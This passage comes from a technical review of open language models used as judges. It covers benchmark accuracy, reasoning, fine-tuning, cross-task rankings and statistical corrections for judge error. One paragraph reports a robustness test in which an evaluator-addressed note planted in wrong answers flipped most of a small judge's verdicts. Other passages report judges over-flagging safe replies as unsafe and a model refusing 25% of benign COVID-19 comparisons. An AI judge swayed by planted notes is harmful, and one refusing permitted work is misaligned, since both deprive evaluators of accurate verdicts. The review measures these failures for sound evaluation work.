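| RewardBench, hard chat | Qwen3 4B | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | Qwen3 4B | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | Qwen3 4B | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3.5 4B | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar | Qwen3.5 4B | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen3.5 4B | 72.3% | 85.0% |

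The gains are largest when the judge has to check a solution or look past superficial appeal. The measured gains for Qwen3.5 are probably not exact, because Subramanian averaged both answer orders without reasoning but used only one order with reasoning. He also limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had to force a verdict in 26% to 63% of cases, so a higher limit might have changed the results.

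*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and coding. It did little for safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made verdicts worse, for example by introducing an irrelevant consideration. For safety, Jayarao and colleagues found that a rubric was more useful, raising Qwen3 4B's score from 84.2% to 95.3% without reasoning.

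Some models are too small to judge well even with reasoning. Qwen3 0.6B scored below 50%, the level of guessing, on hard chat and safety with and without reasoning.

Reasoning may help mid-sized judges less, but few controlled tests cover them. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of answers about images, found clear gains for models with 8 billion parameters and little benefit at about 30 billion. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, which had reference answers, also gained almost nothing from extra reasoning. Most of the tests above have a correct answer, so they do not show whether reasoning helps a judge predict people's votes.

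Reasoning can be slow even when it adds a modest amount of calculation, because a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. Jayarao and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 4B needed at most 2.5 times as much calculation per verdict with reasoning as without. On Subramanian's laptop, Qwen3.5 4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict with reasoning. At that rate, 10,000 verdicts would take about two weeks, though a server could run many at once.

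A reference answer can sometimes replace the reasoning. Subramanian also tested Kev-4B, an open model of the same size that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. It took 0.7 seconds per verdict and scored 66.6% on JudgeBench, or 88.0% when given a reference answer from the closed GPT-5.6. A team that judges many answers to the same question can use one reference for all of them, if it is correct.

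Small judges can also be easy to manipulate. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each pair, Qwen3.5 4B without reasoning reversed 77% of its correct verdicts, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6. He did not test larger open general models, so the result may reflect this particular model as much as its size. The same check is worth running on any judge before using it on text from people who might want to influence its verdict.

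### How developers train judges

The simplest method is imitation. A strong model judges thousands of texts, and a smaller model learns to write the same verdicts. JudgeLM and the first version of Prometheus learned from GPT-4, and PandaLM from GPT-3.5.

Developers can also train on preference pairs. A reward model learns to assign each answer a score r, so that

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

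where σ converts the difference into a probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead adjusts an ordinary language model so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β[log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋)]).

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives to a text, q is the probability the original model gave it, and + and − mark the preferred and rejected texts. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. To train a judge, the preferred text can be a correct verdict and the rejected text an incorrect one.

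With reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and the training program rewards it when the verdict matches the gold label. This requires gold labels reliable enough to base rewards on, but no reasoning from another model for the judge to copy.

The TruthfulQA judges and the small checkers that detect unsupported claims are also trained models, but each was built for one kind of question. Developers presented JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus as more general judges.

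### Trained judges outside their own tests

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four trained judges on one another's tests. The first three columns show agreement with the labels on pairs of answers, and the last shows the correlation with grades for single answers.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
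|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test, but the grades in that test came from an earlier version of GPT-4, so the score partly measures how closely Prometheus copied that version's grading. Prometheus did much worse when Huang and colleagues had it choose directly between two answers, matching only 25% of the labels on JudgeLM's test. The 54% in the table comes from grading each answer separately and comparing the grades.

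The pairwise judges held up better on one another's tests. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, so changing the format seems to have hurt performance more than changing the dataset.

The trained judges were also easy to mislead. On the parts of LLMBar where the worse answer is superficially appealing, they chose the better answer between 17% and 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

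The fine-tuned judges also often ignored new instructions. On HaluEval's dialogue part, Auto-J was right 63% of the time when prompted to judge factuality and 65% with its usual prompt about general quality. GPT-4 scored 85%. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt lowered its score on its own test from 82% to 69%. Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can only pick a label, on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM. They conclude that training had turned each judge into a classifier for a single task.

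The conclusion fits these results, but the four judges were built on Llama models from 2023 or their derivatives. Huang and colleagues also compared them only with closed models, so they did not show that an open model of the same size without special training would have done better.

Biskupski and Kleber did make such a comparison, and found that Prometheus 2 7B, a later version that accepts custom criteria, did worse than Qwen2.5 7B on every task except spotting personal information. Four models trained to filter harmful content also did worse on average, although IBM's Granite 3 Guardian won on four of the six tasks that matched its training. The comparison put Prometheus 2 at a disadvantage, because it was designed to use a grading scale and a reference answer, while the tasks required a yes-or-no verdict and mostly had no reference. It was also built on Mistral 7B, which had itself failed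 the accuracy cut, so its training as a judge may not explain the whole gap.

### Newer judges trained to reason

Judges trained with reinforcement learning seem to adapt better to new formats. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained two image judges to answer yes or no about one image at a time, then tested them on choosing between two images. The judge trained with reinforcement learning applied what it had learned to the new format, while the one trained by imitation struggled.

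*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TIR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that can run code while it judges. The table compares it with two other reasoning judges at judging pairs of answers. The JudgeBench figures are rounded down.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42% |
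| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 89.1% | 83.7% | 72% |
| RRM 32B | 91.2% | 85.4% | 76% |

J1's JudgeBench score is lower than random guessing would achieve if each pair were judged in a single order, so it may come from a stricter method that requires the same verdict in both orders. TIR-Judge-Zero learned without first imitating a stronger model, yet on RewardBench and RM-Bench it slightly outperformed a version that had. It could also grade answers one at a time, although its RewardBench score then fell to 81.4%, a much smaller drop than Prometheus had when its format changed.

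These judges address part of Huang and colleagues' criticism, but general models have improved too. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5 4B scored 84% on JudgeBench in Subramanian's test, higher than any judge in the table. The scoring methods may differ, but a team should at least compare a trained judge with the newest general model of similar size.

*JudgePanel* (2026) reached a similar conclusion when it compared existing judges. DeepSeek-GRM 27B, a judge trained with imitation and reinforcement learning, scored 56.5% on JudgeBench, while a general 8B DeepSeek-R1 model scored 56.6%. Think-J 32B scored 63.7%. Most of the trained judges showed position bias. The paper reports that its own trained judge beat them all, but as with TIR-Judge, the result comes from the model's developers.

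### Tuning a judge on a team's own labels

In *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026), Together AI, which sells fine-tuning and hosts open models, used DPO to tune gpt-oss 120B on about 5,400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. On 297 other items from the same benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 62.6%, just above GPT-5.2's 61.6%.

The lead over GPT-5.2 is only three items, and each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points. Tuning also lowered Qwen3 235B from 62.6% to 61.3%. Both models had trained on the better and worse answers rather than on verdicts about them, so they were learning to write good answers and only indirectly to judge them.

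Ties make the comparison harder to interpret. Together AI ran both answer orders and counted ties as errors, so a judge could raise its score by declaring fewer ties. Before tuning, gpt-oss picked the wrong answer on 57 items and GPT-5.2 on 43. Excluding ties, gpt-oss was right 75% of the time and GPT-5.2 81%. Together AI also describes the labels as human preferences, although RewardBench 2 deliberately avoided preference votes.

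Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that tuning can work. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 judges on labels from 17 datasets and tested them on new pairs from the same datasets.

| Judge | Untuned | 256 labelled pairs per dataset | All training pairs, about 2,000 per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 75.7% |

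Fine-tuned on all the training pairs, the 4B judge outperformed the untuned 27B judge, but fine-tuning on only 256 pairs per dataset made little difference. Some of the gain probably came from learning each dataset's quirks, such as the style differences in RM-Bench. For a team with only a few hundred labels, a larger model or a better prompt is probably safer than fine-tuning, and the labels will be more useful for testing the judge.

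## Whether one judge works across tasks

A team that needs to judge truth, faithfulness and preference would save effort by using one model for all three. Strictly speaking, each new prompt makes a new judge, so the practical question is whether one model can do all three jobs with suitable instructions for each.

Researchers usually answer this by comparing rankings, to see whether the model that comes first on one task also comes first on the others. A team choosing a judge has more use for the accuracy it would give up by running one model everywhere. If κ(j, t) is the kappa of judge j on task t, that loss is

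loss(j, t) = highest κ on t among the available judges − κ(j, t).

The two approaches can give different results. A model that ranks fourth on every task may score almost as well as the best model on each, while one that ranks first on two tasks may score far below the best on the third.

### Twenty-one judges on three tests

Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on three pairwise tests in March and April 2026, with one prompt template and a temperature of 0. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons labelled by human votes, the 350 JudgeBench pairs in which one answer is correct, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs, most of which have a clear winner. The table shows the kappas of the eight open judges, their ranks among all 21, and how far each fell behind the best open judge on the test where that gap was largest.

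| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 (6th) | 0.720 (4th) | 0.873 (7th) | 0.025 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) | 0.045 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) | 0.056 |
| GLM-5 | 0.442 (11th) | 0.596 (11th) | 0.838 (9th) | 0.124 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) | 0.175 |
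| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) | 0.431 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) | 0.437 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20th) | 0.271 (21st) | 0.679 (19th) | 0.449 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, the largest change of any judge. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between some pair of tests. Norman and colleagues conclude that rankings do not transfer from one test to another.

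How well a judge's rank on one test predicts its rank on another depends on the tests. The published ranks on JudgeBench and RewardBench have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, so a team could predict one ranking fairly well from the other. MT-Bench's correlation with either test is only about 0.5. It is also the only one of the three whose labels all come from people's votes.

### How much a single judge loses

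Three different open models achieved the best open kappas, which are 0.486 on MT-Bench, 0.720 on JudgeBench and 0.880 on RewardBench. Running all three would gain very little over running Kimi K2.5 alone, which is 0.025 below the best kappa on MT-Bench, equal to it on JudgeBench and 0.007 below it on RewardBench. The model gpt-oss 120B does nearly as well and had the lowest input price of the 21 judges, at $0.15 per million tokens, compared with $0.60 for Kimi and $0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

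Llama 3.3 70B loses only 0.021 on MT-Bench and 0.111 on RewardBench, but 0.437 on JudgeBench. It picked the correct JudgeBench answer 66% of the time, compared with 86% for Kimi.

Rankings exaggerate the differences on MT-Bench because the scores are so close together. The gap in kappa between 5th and 15th place is 0.030 on MT-Bench and 0.249 on JudgeBench. Each MT-Bench kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, so much of the order in the middle of that ranking could be due to chance. MiniMax M2.7, which rose from 17th to 5th, was only 0.035 behind Llama at 17th.

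Whether ties are counted can also change how the judges rank on MT-Bench. DeepSeek V3.2 leads Kimi by 0.025 in kappa but trails it in accuracy, 84.5% to 84.6%, probably because only the kappas include ties. This also helps explain why the kappas are so far below the accuracies.

The choice of test matters when a team has to pick one judge for all tasks. The open judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench is DeepSeek V3.2, which loses 0.175 on JudgeBench. Kimi K2.5, the top open judge on JudgeBench, and gpt-oss 120B, the top one on RewardBench, lose no more than 0.045 on any test. JudgeBench and RewardBench separated the judges more clearly than MT-Bench did, and in this comparison they were the safer basis for the choice.

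### Whether size explains the losses

The three open judges with the smallest losses are all well above mid-sized. The only mid-sized judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, have losses above 0.4. But size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Mixtral 8x22B is larger than either of them and has the largest loss in the table.

Age fits the results at least as well. Mixtral, Llama and Qwen 3 8B are the three oldest open judges in the comparison, released between April 2024 and April 2025. The other five came out in August 2025 or later. A newer mid-sized model might therefore transfer better across tasks. In *Apertus 1.5*, Qwen3.6 27B averaged 84% on JudgeBench, close to Kimi K2.5's 86% in this comparison, although the prompts differed.

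Differences in reasoning settings may also have helped some judges. Norman and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could, to keep the comparison fair, but their configuration table lists no such setting for gpt-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7. Those two models rose from 12th and 17th on MT-Bench to 6th and 5th on JudgeBench, where reasoning should help most. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.720 with reasoning turned off, so extended reasoning does not explain its score. Qwen 3 8B also had reasoning turned off, which may have lowered its JudgeBench score a lot, since reasoning greatly helped the smaller Qwen3.5 4B on that benchmark in Subramanian's tests.

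The comparison supports using one large, recent open model to choose between answers in English. It provides much weaker evidence about the other tasks, because all three tests are pairwise and none measures faithfulness to a source.

### Stability on one task does not guarantee it on another

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges repeatedly on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives the open judges' flip rates.

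| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10% | 12% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19% | 37% |

On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B reversed its verdict twice as often as Kimi K2.5 when the order of the answers changed, though it looked steadier than Kimi on MT-Bench. A team should therefore repeat this position check on each task, using pairs as hard as the ones the judge will face.

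Position bias accounts for only some of Llama's errors on JudgeBench. When Llama's verdict reverses because the answers are swapped, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. Its overall accuracy is 66%, so it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, and wrong on about 28%.

Qwen 3 8B had the highest chance-corrected agreement of any judge across repeated runs of MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the highest position bias, at 0.192. Norman and colleagues define that bias as the distance between 0.5 and the first position's share of wins, which would mean that one position won 69% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 19% flip rate, because without ties, reversals on 19% of pairs can move the share by at most 9.5 percentage points. The 0.192 may really be the difference between the two positions' shares.

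### An earlier test on 20 datasets

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of tasks. They tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 labelled items, including summaries, translations, dialogue replies and logical arguments. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench.

Where possible, the researchers prompted the models with the instructions given to the human annotators, and told them to answer with a label and no explanation. If a reply contained no usable label, they substituted a random one. For some datasets, they estimated a human ceiling by measuring how well a single annotator agreed with the annotators' combined label. The table shows kappas for four of the nine open models and for GPT-4o on some of the datasets with fixed labels.

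| Dataset and question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4o (closed) | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS: does the article support the summary? | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar, natural: which answer follows the instruction? | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 | – |
| LLMBar, adversarial: the same, with a tempting wrong answer | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.58 | – |
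| CoLA: is the sentence acceptable English? | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.34 | – |
| Inferential strategies: is the logic sound? | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| DICES-990: is the chatbot's reply safe? | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Good performance at judging faithfulness did not predict good performance at choosing between answers. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are faithful, Llama 3.1 70B was almost as close to the combined human label as a single annotator was, and the two Mixtral models were only slightly behind. But on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which tests choosing between answers, Mixtral 8x7B was 0.40 behind Llama 3.1 70B.

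Bavaresco and colleagues found that no model was the best judge on every task, and they question the common practice of relying on a single one. But the models' scores suggest that Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model, was a reasonable all-round judge among the open models of 2024. Apart from two dialogue datasets with only 60 replies each, it was never more than 0.19 behind the best open model in kappa or rank correlation, and it was usually much closer. On some tasks, however, every model did badly, so being close to the best did not make it a good judge.

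The two small dialogue datasets, Topical Chat and Persona Chat, gave erratic results. On the two yes-or-no questions about each Topical Chat reply, Llama 3.1 8B had an average kappa of 0.57 and the 70B version had −0.02. Given the spread between the two questions, the smaller model must have scored close to 1 on one and close to 0.1 on the other. Nearly all the replies probably had the same label on at least one question, in which case a few different verdicts could move kappa from 0 to nearly 1. These datasets are too small to show whether a model that judges summaries well can also judge dialogue.

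The effect of the ban on explanations depended on the task. In a separate run, Bavaresco and colleagues asked nine of the models to think step by step. Llama 3.1 70B's kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.92 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, stayed at 0.70 on QAGS, and fell from 0.38 to 0.10 on a dataset of explanations for logical inferences. A team that uses one model for every task may still need to allow reasoning on some tasks and not others.

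### Four tasks and four different winners

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges for sensitivity to wording and also measured their accuracy on four tasks. For each task, they chose an accuracy threshold and counted the judges that reached it.

| Task | Most accurate judge | Its accuracy | Always giving the commonest label | Judges reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Gemini 3.7 Flash (closed) | 96.0% | 50.0% | 21 (threshold 75%) |
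| Relevance | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.9% | 50.0% | 25 (threshold 70%) |
| Preference | Gemma 4 31B | 89.2% | 50.0% | 24 (threshold 65%) |
| Coherence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 45.2% | 34.8% | 6 (threshold 40%) |

A different judge was most accurate on each of the four tasks, and two of those judges were open-weight. The paper names only the most accurate judge on each task, so its tables do not show, for example, how much less accurate Gemma 4 31B is than the best judge on factuality. Bellibatlu and colleagues released every verdict, so anyone could calculate the difference.

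The counts show that most judges were usable on more than one task. Since 21 judges reached the factuality threshold and 24 reached the preference threshold, at least 20 of the 25 reached both, and all of them reached the relevance threshold. The thresholds are modest, though, and the researchers set two of the four when they could already see the accuracies. Alibaba's seven models also strongly influence the counts.

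The name of a task is a poor guide to how well a judge will perform on it, as Gemma 4 31B's results on human preference show. Its 89.2% accuracy on MT-Bench pairs, with two equally common labels, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. *JudgeArena* reported a kappa of 0.17 for the same model on Arena votes, which are also human preferences. Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only MT-Bench pairs with at least two votes and a clear majority, and annotators were unanimous on about three quarters of them. Arena usually has one vote per pair. A team predicting individual users' choices should expect a kappa closer to 0.17.

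Dev and colleagues likewise found no judge that was reliable in every setting they tried, though their tests were very small.

### When the judge lacks the knowledge

Uneven results can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Missing knowledge most likely explains Llama 3.3 70B's large loss on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

Llama models of this size do much better when the prompt contains the information they need. Llama 3.1 70B came close to the human ceiling on QAGS, where the prompt includes the article. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, correct reference answers greatly improved Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts. If missing knowledge is the problem, adding references may help more than replacing the model.

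A lack of knowledge does not explain every failure. The adversarial pairs in LLMBar test whether an answer follows its instruction, which seldom requires obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B still did worse than chance on them, presumably because the wrong answers looked better. The 70B model improved when it could reason first, which suggests that it could tell the answers apart but often failed to when it had to answer immediately. For that kind of error, reasoning is worth trying before references.

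### When the labels mean something different

A judge can also understand a text but draw the line between labels differently from the annotators. This seems to have happened with DICES, where annotators could label a chatbot's reply "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Bavaresco and colleagues report that the models tended to choose "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". All the models in the table had negative kappas on the largest DICES set, so replacing one with another would not have helped.

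Explaining the label more fully did not help either. On a smaller DICES set labelled by experts, a more detailed explanation of safety in the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from −0.13 to −0.36, and six worked examples lowered it to −0.22. The extra detail may have made the model even more cautious. Because its errors are mostly safe replies labelled unsafe, a team could try instructions that define when a reply counts as safe.

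How well a judge agrees with human labels may also depend on who supplied them. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model's grades correlated better with non-experts' grades than with experts'. They suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, and that experts apply stricter criteria. But the experts and non-experts mostly graded different datasets, so the difference could come from the material. A team whose experts define what counts as correct should test the judge on those experts' labels, even if it already has plenty of crowdworker labels.

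Part of Llama 3.3 70B's drop between MT-Bench and JudgeBench could also come from a difference in what the labels mean. A judge that misses the same errors as human voters is marked right on MT-Bench, where the labels record votes, but wrong on JudgeBench, where they record correctness. Such a judge misses the errors because it lacks knowledge, but this lowers its score only when the labels change, so the scores alone cannot separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of different labels.

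### When the test or the replies are the problem

Some of the apparent unevenness across tasks comes from tests that barely separate the judges. In coherence scoring, the best of 25 judges was about 10 percentage points more accurate than a rule that gives every summary a 4. With 250 summaries, the best judge's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The gold labels are the rounded average of three annotators' ratings, so a judge can miss the label by one rating point because the average fell just above or below a half. A judge's rank on such a test is weak evidence of whether it would be a poor choice for the job.

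Refusals and unreadable replies can also lower a model's score on one task without affecting the others. On the medical safety dataset in JUDGE-BENCH, only 35% of GPT-4o's replies contained a usable label, and random labels replaced the rest, pulling its score towards zero. In the experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 25% of the requests to compare passages about COVID-19, although another Claude model refused none.

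Open models had a milder version of this problem. Gemma 4 31B gave no unreadable replies on factuality, coherence or preference, but 9% of its replies on relevance were unreadable. Llama 3.3 70B's rate also rose on relevance, to 6%. The prompts may be the cause, since two of the five relevance prompts did not require a one-word answer.

| Possible cause | How to check | What to try |
|---|---|---|
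| Missing knowledge | Add correct reference answers to a sample and see whether errors fall sharply | References, or a model that can answer the questions |
| Missed details | Allow reasoning on the same sample | Reasoning for that task only |
| Labels with another meaning | See whether most errors run in one direction | Clearer rules for borderline cases |
| A test that barely separates judges | Compare the judges item by item, with a margin of error | More labels or harder items |
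| Refusals and unreadable replies | Count them separately for each task | A stricter reply format, or another model for sensitive text |

### Choosing one model or several

A team can calculate the loss on its own labels. Suppose it has 200 labelled items for each job and tests two models with a suitable prompt for each.

| Job and measure | Model A | Model B | Loss from using A |
|---|---|---|---|
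| Truth, balanced accuracy | 84% | 71% | 0 |
| Faithfulness, balanced accuracy | 78% | 81% | 3 points |
| Preference, accuracy | 66% | 68% | 2 points |

Model A is the obvious choice if the team wants only one judge, because Model B scores 13 points lower on truth, a gap much larger than the uncertainty. Model B appears to score 2 or 3 points higher on faithfulness and preference, but each score has a margin of error of at least 5 points. Even a paired comparison on 200 items would often fail to confirm such a small gain.

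The balance changes if one job matters far more than the others. A company that checks 100,000 replies a month for faithfulness, but compares chatbots only once a quarter, could reasonably label more faithfulness items to find out whether Model B's 3-point lead is real. Averaging the losses across the three jobs would hide how much that lead could matter to the company, because it weights the jobs equally.

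Norman and colleagues recommend testing every judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, which would have exposed Llama 3.3 70B's weakness. A team that also needs a faithfulness judge should add a third test with sources in the prompt, because a pairwise correctness test doesn't directly show whether the judge will reject a true statement that its source does not support.

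## Using verdicts from an imperfect judge

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the team using it knows roughly how often it errs and in which direction. How accurate the judge must be depends on the job. A team estimating how often a chatbot is wrong can adjust for the judge's usual error rates, but a decision to block one reply depends on a single verdict.

### Correcting a measured rate

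Suppose a company uses a judge to estimate how often its chatbot gives a wrong reply. The positive class is now "wrong", so the judge's recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of wrong replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of correct replies that it leaves unflagged. If a share t of the replies are wrong, Collot and colleagues' formula for a measured rate gives the share that the judge flags:

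f = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives the true rate:

t = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates a chatbot's true error rate from the share of its replies that a judge flags and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 80% of wrong replies and 15% of correct ones. If a chatbot is wrong on 10% of its replies, the judge flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 21.5% of its replies. If another chatbot is wrong on 20%, the judge flags 28%. Both rates are too high, and the 10-point gap between the chatbots has shrunk to 6.5 points. The correction gives (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 10% for the first chatbot and (0.28 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 20% for the second.

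The company has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge has graded 2,000 replies, and people and the judge have both labelled another 200, about 20 of which are wrong. The corrected rate of 10% then has a margin of error of about 8 points. Counting the errors people found in the 200 labelled replies, without using the judge, would give a margin of about 4 points.

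Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity. Nine in ten replies are correct, so an error of one point in the specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.4 points, while the same error in the sensitivity moves it by 0.15 points. The formula can also return an impossible rate, such as −4.6% if the judge flagged only 12% of replies. That can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the specificity was measured on a different kind of text.

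### When the judge is more lenient towards one chatbot

The correction fails if a team applies one pair of error rates to chatbots for which the judge's error rates differ. In this example, the judge misses more of Chatbot B's errors and raises fewer false alarms about B's answers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
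| Flagged replies | 28% | 16% |
| Rate after correction with A's figures | 20% | 1.5% |

The chatbots are equally accurate, but the rates at which the judge flags their answers differ by 12 points, and the correction widens the gap to 18.5 points. Using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on B's answers would give the correct figure of 20%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of unequal leniency. Qwen2.5 72B marked free-text answers to hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. A judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, with the same error rates for both models, would have accepted more of Llama's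 answers. Free-text accuracy may differ from multiple-choice accuracy, but it would have to differ a lot to reverse a 10-point gap.

The bias extends beyond a judge's own family. Goel and colleagues tested nine open judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, they found correlations between similarity and marks ranging from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 judges. Choosing a judge from another developer may not fully remove the bias. Reference answers would probably help, as they did in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. The safest approach is to label a random sample of each chatbot's replies and calculate the judge's error rate on each sample.

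### How many human labels a judge can save

The plain correction uses human labels only to measure the judge, although they also provide a direct estimate of the chatbot's error rate. Better methods use them for both. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the variance of such an estimate when people have labelled n replies and the judge alone has labelled N more:

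variance = human-only variance × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Several leading methods, including prediction-powered inference, reach this variance in large samples.

The variance cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times its original value, however large N becomes. For the judge in the first example and a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, ρ² is 0.23, so even unlimited verdicts would reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to about 775. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the team would still need about 395.

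The saving is smaller still when the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the chatbot's replies. ρ² then stays below one half, so the judge saves less than half the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved this limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024). If the chatbot is wrong on 2% of replies, a judge that is right 95% of the time could save at most 27% of the labels.

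The limit arises because the team has to learn the judge's error rates from the same human labels. If the team already knew those rates exactly, more verdicts would keep improving the estimate. Shen and colleagues try to capture some of this benefit with constrained maximum likelihood, which looks for the chatbot error rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity that together best explain all the labels. The method considers only judge error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible.

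In tests of the method on harmful text, Llama 3.1 8B checked the output of a toxic-comment classifier, and Llama 3.3 70B looked for unsafe replies from a small chatbot. The mean squared error of the estimated rate was up to about 9% lower than with existing methods, roughly the benefit of 10% more human labels. Applying the method separately to groups of replies, sorted by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. But if the range for the judge's error rate excludes the true value, the estimate will be biased, and collecting more verdicts will not remove the bias.

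### Modelling how judges and people differ

For graded answers and preferences, a team may want to predict what people would have said about each item. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do this with a model called Bridge, which treats a judge's underlying score for an answer as

judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and each γ measures how much more or less weight that feature has in the judge's scores than in people's verdicts. The software fits these numbers to some human labels, and can then use them to calculate the probability of each human verdict from a judge's score.

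Three of the six judges tested with Bridge were open: Llama 3.1 8B, and two models trained for judging, Selene 1 Mini and Prometheus 2. Using between 20 and 320 human labels and no features, Bridge improved the judges' average accuracy and probabilities on both graded answers and Arena votes. An ordinary logistic regression also improved on the raw verdicts, and Bridge clearly outperformed it only on the graded answers.

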